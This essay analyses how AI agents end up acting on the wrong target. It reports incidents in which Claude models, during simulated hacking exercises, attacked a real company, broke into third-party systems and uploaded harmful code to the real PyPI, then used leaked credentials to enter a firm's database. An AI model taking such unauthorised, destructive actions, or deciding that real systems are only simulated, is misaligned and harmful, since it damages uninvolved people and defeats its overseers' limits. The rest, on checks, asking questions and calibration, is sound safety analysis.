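More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that access was forbidden had a large effect. If Claude had attacked because it thought its target was simulated, the registration record should have had some effect. The results fit the September explanation much better, though reruns from edited transcripts may not match what the model would have done in the original situation.

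### How far this was a failure of reference

Irregular chose the name for a fictional company, represented in the scenario by a simulated system. The real company has a similar name with a separate history. On Kripke's picture, these are two names with different origins, and Claude used the fictional company's name to find things that belonged to the real one. A memory system makes much the same mistake when it merges the records of two women because both are called Ana Ruiz.

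But it is unclear whether Claude thought the two companies were the same. It thought it most likely that a real company had agreed to take part. If that was its view during the attack, Claude was thinking about the right company and knew it was real, but was mistaken about permission. We can't tell from the resampling results which reading is right, because an established business could be either the company the task named or a separate company that had joined the exercise.

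On either reading, the evidence was poor. Reachability indicates that a system belongs to the exercise only if systems outside it are unreachable. The prompt gave Claude reason to assume this at first, but a live website with hundreds of real users was evidence against it. Without that assumption, reachability shows nothing, because any public website is reachable from the internet. The only other evidence was the name, which was weak because companies often have similar names.

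Claude attacked this particular company because of the shared name, but recklessness explains more of the harm. When asked, Claude gave answers that implied about a one-in-four chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and even a much smaller chance would have been a good reason not to delete a user's account. When the researchers reran key moments of the attack without asking, it questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning just 1.5% of the time. A more careful agent could have made the same mistake about the name and then checked it before doing any damage.

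### Targets that disappeared

An internal research model was partway through a task to break into a machine when that machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The description "the machine I have to break into" then no longer referred to any running machine. The model spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It assumed nearby machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

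In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models was the only one to stop when it realised its target was real. The stop looked more like luck after researchers repeatedly reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, since it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never backed off when they changed the company's name or other details to look fictitious, and it always did when they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

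Whether the name had a real bearer affected what the research model did, whereas Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had called real. But the research model usually failed to infer that the name referred to something real from the name alone.

The reruns also suggest what the model's goal was about. When the researchers gave it only clear evidence that the internet was real, it attacked nobody, but it always started looking for another simulated target. The task had given it particular machines to attack, yet it acted as though any machine with a flag would do. In other reruns, the instructions let it give up without penalty if its environment had failed, and it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. This suggests that its original plan had no rule for what to do when no target was left.

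An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had such a rule but couldn't follow it. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, the model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort. A fault in the harness kept the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into a third party's system that it took to be part of the exercise.

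### A package name that Claude gave a bearer

In the remaining incident, the empty name was for a software package. Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its fictional environment with instructions for a made-up company's developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software, but no package by that name existed. As with the package names that models invent, the name would refer to whatever someone uploaded under it. Claude uploaded harmful code under that name, expecting the fictional company to install it.

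The registry was the real PyPI, where the package was available for up to an hour and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One system exposed its owner's credentials, and Claude used them to enter that firm's database. When Claude uploaded the package, it didn't know the firm existed. Claude planned to target whoever installed the package, and it wrongly expected only one company to fit that description. An agent can therefore harm a particular victim through a plan that contains no thought about that victim.

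Claude's mistake about PyPI itself was a false belief, not a failure of reference. Claude was in contact with the real registry, so on a causal account its thoughts about that registry were about PyPI, but it believed that PyPI was a copy. Early in the run, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real registry would be wrong, and then convinced itself that it was dealing with a simulation.

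That belief wasn't reasonable given the evidence. When separate copies of the model saw each result from the run in isolation, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% that way. Near the point where Claude committed to its plan, adding evidence that the registry was real made it acknowledge this possibility in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without that evidence, so recognising that the registry might be real made little difference to what it did. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns.

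### Promises to a particular person

An agent that acts on the wrong person may also break a commitment to someone else. Suppose the office agent tells Ana that it will send her the final logo files on Friday, and adds the task "Send the logo files to the Hartley owner" to its list. On Thursday Marta takes over the contract, so on Friday the agent sends the files to her. It has completed the task on its list but hasn't kept its promise to Ana. Even if an agent can't make promises of its own, the company made this promise through the agent, and it still hasn't been kept.

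A promise has a recipient as well as a content, so there are two places where a description might matter:

- The agent promised Ana that Ana would get the files.
- The agent promised Ana that whoever owned the Hartley contract on Friday would get the files.

Sending the files to Marta would break the promise in the upper line but keep the one in the lower line. Either promise is made to Ana, so she is the one who can release the agent from it. Marta doesn't gain that power just because she now fits Ana's record.

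Robert Kraut's *Love De Re* (1986) discusses a similar feature of love and compares it to the way names refer. Someone who loves Ana loves that particular woman, and wouldn't accept a stranger with all the same qualities in her place. Having those qualities wouldn't make the stranger the person Ana's name refers to, either. A promise is also made to a particular person, though it needn't involve affection. If the company owes Ana a refund and pays it to her exact double, it still owes Ana the money.

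An agent can still give Ana what it promised without having a singular thought about her. A script that sends refunds to a list of account numbers can pay her without having thoughts about anyone. But a payment may not keep a promise merely by reaching the right person. Suppose you promise a friend 50 euros, forget, and then lose 50 euros to her at cards. She has the money, but few people would say that you kept your promise, because the promise had nothing to do with why she got it. For an agent, a record that leads from the original conversation to the payment could connect the payment to the promise, but a search that happens to return Ana's account because she fits some description could not.

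Some duties are owed to whoever fits a description. An agent that detects a fire should warn everyone in the building, not only the people it has records on. A discount for the first ten customers on Monday is also open to anyone until ten people have claimed it. After that, the company owes it to those ten in particular.

Merging two people's records can make two promises look like one. Suppose an agent promises a tax form to a designer named Ana Ruiz and another to an accountant with the same name. If the memory system combines these promises into one entry, "Send Ana Ruiz her tax form", the agent will cross it off after sending one form. The other woman will still be waiting for hers, and nothing on the list will show that the company owes her one.

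A record that contains an empty name can still document a real promise. Suppose a company's agent promises Marta a logo by Friday, and a faulty summary records this as a promise to Ana Ruiz, whom the model has invented. The company still owes Marta the logo, because she is the person the agent was talking to. An evaluator who discovers that the name is empty and deletes the record may also delete the only note of the promise to Marta.

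## Choosing checks that make an action reach the right thing

Suppose the company employs two women called Ana Ruiz, one in Lisbon with account 4471 and one in Porto with account 4417. The manager asks the office agent to revoke Ana Ruiz's access. Before it closes an account, the agent can run these checks:

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm that the target exists | Invented names, deleted files | A real target that nobody meant | One lookup |
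| Resolve the name to one identifier | Namesakes, if the lookup shows them | Namesakes that the lookup leaves out | A lookup, and a question if several people match |
| Carry the identifier through the plan | A later search that returns someone else | A wrong choice at the start | Almost nothing |
| Recheck before an irreversible step | Changes since the first lookup | A mistake that the recheck repeats | Another lookup |
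| Stop if the target is missing | A switch to the nearest match | A wrong target that is present | An unfinished task that someone has to pick up |

A lookup is usually quick, but the model then has to run again to read the result. In *CAR-bench*, a test of in-car assistants, Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026) measured about 23 seconds per model call for GPT-5 and about one second for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

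### Confirming that the target exists

Checking that the agent has supplied an identifier isn't enough. In *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026), a Llama model invented the job number 12345 in 25 download requests. The software found no stored record with that number, and its fallback never ran because it covered only requests without a job number.

A "not found" error can also mislead, because the tool may have looked in the wrong place. The same system needs to know a job's type to send a status query to the right address. With the model Qwen 3 32B, 78 of 88 status queries returned "not found" in one configuration and 10 of 86 in another. Five of those 10 were for jobs that didn't exist.

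*StateMirror* (2026) confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls in 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent. About half failed when they ran, and the harness rejected the rest. If an invented name happens to belong to something real, the call may succeed, and this method won't count it. An existence check would miss it too.

### Resolving the name to one identifier

Whether an agent notices a namesake depends heavily on what its search tool returns. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations were in that name. In each of 16 such tasks, they kept the request fixed and varied the search result. The table shows how often agents went ahead with the irreversible action.

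| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents were 36 models from many companies. The newest agents, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always opened a second record if the search count included it. If nothing indicated that a second record existed, they acted almost as often as when there was only one.

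Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same whether one record matches or two, it will act without first asking a question equally often in both cases. Better judgement can't fix this, and an instruction to be cautious only makes the agent act less often in both cases. The tool's designer has to make the tool return every match, or at least the number of matches.

The user's words can mislead agents. When the request added "There is only one", the earlier agents that normally acted on a single record went ahead 78% of the time instead of 65%, even though the search had counted two. But when a user falsely said that a folder or other record was empty, most agents stopped if a count showed one item inside. Agents seem to check claims about the record they are about to change and trust claims about other records.

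An agent can also score the candidates and act only if one clearly wins. In Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, the rule for a best candidate *e*₁ and a runner-up *e*₂ is

*s*(*e*₁) > τ and *s*(*e*₁) − *s*(*e*₂) > δ,

where *s* is the score, τ the minimum score and δ the minimum lead. They tested five models on 60 office tasks. Agents that had to act always chose the right tool, but chose the wrong target in 24–26% of runs. Agents with a gate that let them defer never acted on the wrong target, but they completed only 26–32% of tasks, compared with 74–75% without one.

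The gated agents held back unnecessarily more often than the paper suggests. It reports no unnecessary questions, but counts them only on tasks with one plausible candidate. The target was impossible to determine in only about 8% of runs, yet the agents held back in another 60–66% where the request and the records did determine it. People who face that many questions may start approving whatever the agent proposes.

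### What an identifier secures

An identifier works like a name assigned under controlled conditions. The database gives 4471 to one account and doesn't reuse it while that account exists. Nobody can move the number to a different account by misunderstanding a conversation, as Marco Polo did with "Madagascar". If the agent passes 4471 to every later step, those steps all refer to the same account even if Ana changes her surname or gives up the Hartley contract.

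But the number can't show that 4471 was the right account. If the agent swaps two digits, it gets 4417, a real account that also belongs to an Ana Ruiz. Requiring the holder's city as well as the number would catch this error, but requiring her name would not. Some systems also reissue old numbers. And if the number belongs to a merged record, it reliably leads to that record but doesn't single out either of the women described in it.

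An agent also has to keep facts about the target attached to its identifier. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested ten combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 656 cases, such as refunding a duplicate charge. Reading the amount of charge C1 doesn't justify refunding C2, even if the amounts are equal. In tasks that called for a single action, agents made 37–67% of their attempts to act before they had established everything they needed to know. When they had established it, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time.

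The agent also can't tell from a target's identifier whether it has already acted on that target. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose code had failed after making some of its changes. They estimate that 24.6% of these failures led to a harmful recovery, such as one that repeated a change. A separate identifier for each operation should let a system ignore repeats. In a pilot of 17 episodes, however, the model issued a new identifier for the same operation, and harm did not detectably fall. Having the harness issue these identifiers would probably work better.

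### Rechecking, and stopping when the target is missing

If the agent finds Ana's account on Monday and closes it on Friday, the account may have changed hands in between, or the manager may have withdrawn the request. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this interval between checking something and acting on it. A second lookup shortens the interval but can't remove it. A tool can remove it by checking and acting in one operation, for example by closing account 4471 only if its holder is still the Ana in Lisbon. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), *Mind the Gap* combined such tools with rewritten prompts and monitoring, which reduced the share of runs with flaws caused by this interval from 12% to 8%.

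If the account is gone, the agent should report this and stop, not close the account of someone with a similar name, such as Anna Ruis in accounting. A Claude model widened its search in the same way when it attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair, while the other has a single change, such as a missing detail, that makes it wrong to proceed. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

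Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The best score was 69.4% on pairs with a missing detail and 53.3% on pairs with an ambiguous action. When a problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after it had already appeared in a tool result. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The newest models in Zhao and colleagues' test did much better once they could see a second record, but a harness that blocks the call is still safer than a warning the agent may ignore.

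### The decision to ask or act

Let *p* be the probability that the agent has the right target, *H* the harm of acting on the wrong one, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent acts at once, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. If an answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

(1 − *p*)*H* > *c*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.98, that locking out the wrong Ana would cost 500 euros, and that interrupting the manager costs 2 euros. The expected harm of acting is

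(1 − 0.98) × 500 = 10 euros,

so the agent should ask. The two options are equal when *p* = 1 − *c*/*H* = 1 − 2/500 = 0.996, and acting is better only above that. If a mistake cost just 50 euros, acting would be better at any *p* above 0.96.

Some answers leave the right target uncertain. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule, which compares the expected result of the best action before and after the answer. In this example, if the answer would raise the average chance of choosing the right target from *p* to *q*, the question is worth asking when (*q* − *p*)*H* > *c*. Asking "Do you mean Ana Ruiz?" leaves *q* equal to *p*, while asking which city she works in brings *q* close to 1. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 settings.

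If no question would help, the agent can leave both accounts open and pass the request to a person. Even if the delay costs 5 euros, this is better than acting with an expected harm of 10 euros.

### When the agent is too confident

Suppose the agent estimates *p* at 0.999 when it is really 0.98. It calculates an expected harm of 0.50 euros, which is less than the cost of asking, so it acts without asking. Over 1,000 such requests, it will choose the wrong target about 20 times and do 10,000 euros of harm, whereas asking every time would cost 2,000 euros.

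Overconfidence on this scale is plausible. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models judge solutions to 100 coding tasks:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Choosing the right account is a different and often easier task, so these gaps may not carry over. But the rule needs very accurate estimates, because in the example acting is right only if the chance of a mistake is below 0.004. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training cut the average calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual success) from 0.42 to below 0.12. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the error for GPT to 0.01 by statistically adjusting its estimates, but even that is more than twice the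 0.004 threshold.

The company could instead estimate *p* from its own history of lookups. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 250 lookups returned the wrong person, it would need about 750 checked cases with no mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't use *p*. The agent may act only if it has seen that the target is the only match, the user has resolved the doubt, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while it can still undo the action. This standard would prompt too many questions about trivial actions, but it is better for irreversible ones because the agent can't skip asking by overestimating *p*. Being able to undo an action isn't enough. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo the action, 12 acted despite a count of two, and 11 of those told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

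### Asking a question that separates the candidates

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but don't ask what the user means. *CAR-bench* includes 50 tasks in which the agent has to resolve an ambiguity by asking the driver or looking up information such as a stored preference. The agent fails if it asks when it could have looked up the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 each solved 68% of these tasks at least once in three attempts, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 46% all three times and GPT-5 only 36%. Acting too early caused about 90% of the GPT-5 failures that Kirmayr and colleagues analysed.

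Models also differ in how much they gain from asking. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and let agents ask for them. On coding tasks, asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 points to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79%. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that agents would succeed more often and process about 7,700 fewer tokens if their questions about ambiguous context were answered.

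A test with two retail customers shows why the content of the question matters. Zhao and colleagues took 87 customer-service tasks and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the first. The table gives results for 13 earlier agents, tested with a simulated customer who knew their own street, averaged over both orders of the two customers in the database.

| What the lookup did | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's details | Completed the task |
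| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returned the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returned every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returned every match with streets partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returned an account only if the street matched | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

When there was only one such customer, agents completed 66.0% of the tasks, so the street check barely reduced task completion. Hiding part of each street worked less well than it seems, because in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where they could, agents read out both street names and asked the customer to choose. The table doesn't count this as revealing details.

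Two of the newest models also changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations when the lookup returned only the other customer. Across these tests they made 14 changes after questioning whether they had the right account. Ten of those changes came after an answer that couldn't distinguish the two customers, and none came after an answer that could.

The street check never chose a wrong account because it is designed to find the account that matches the details given, which works as long as the customer is truthful. But anyone who knows Ana's street can give it, so the company still has to confirm that the person asking is Ana.
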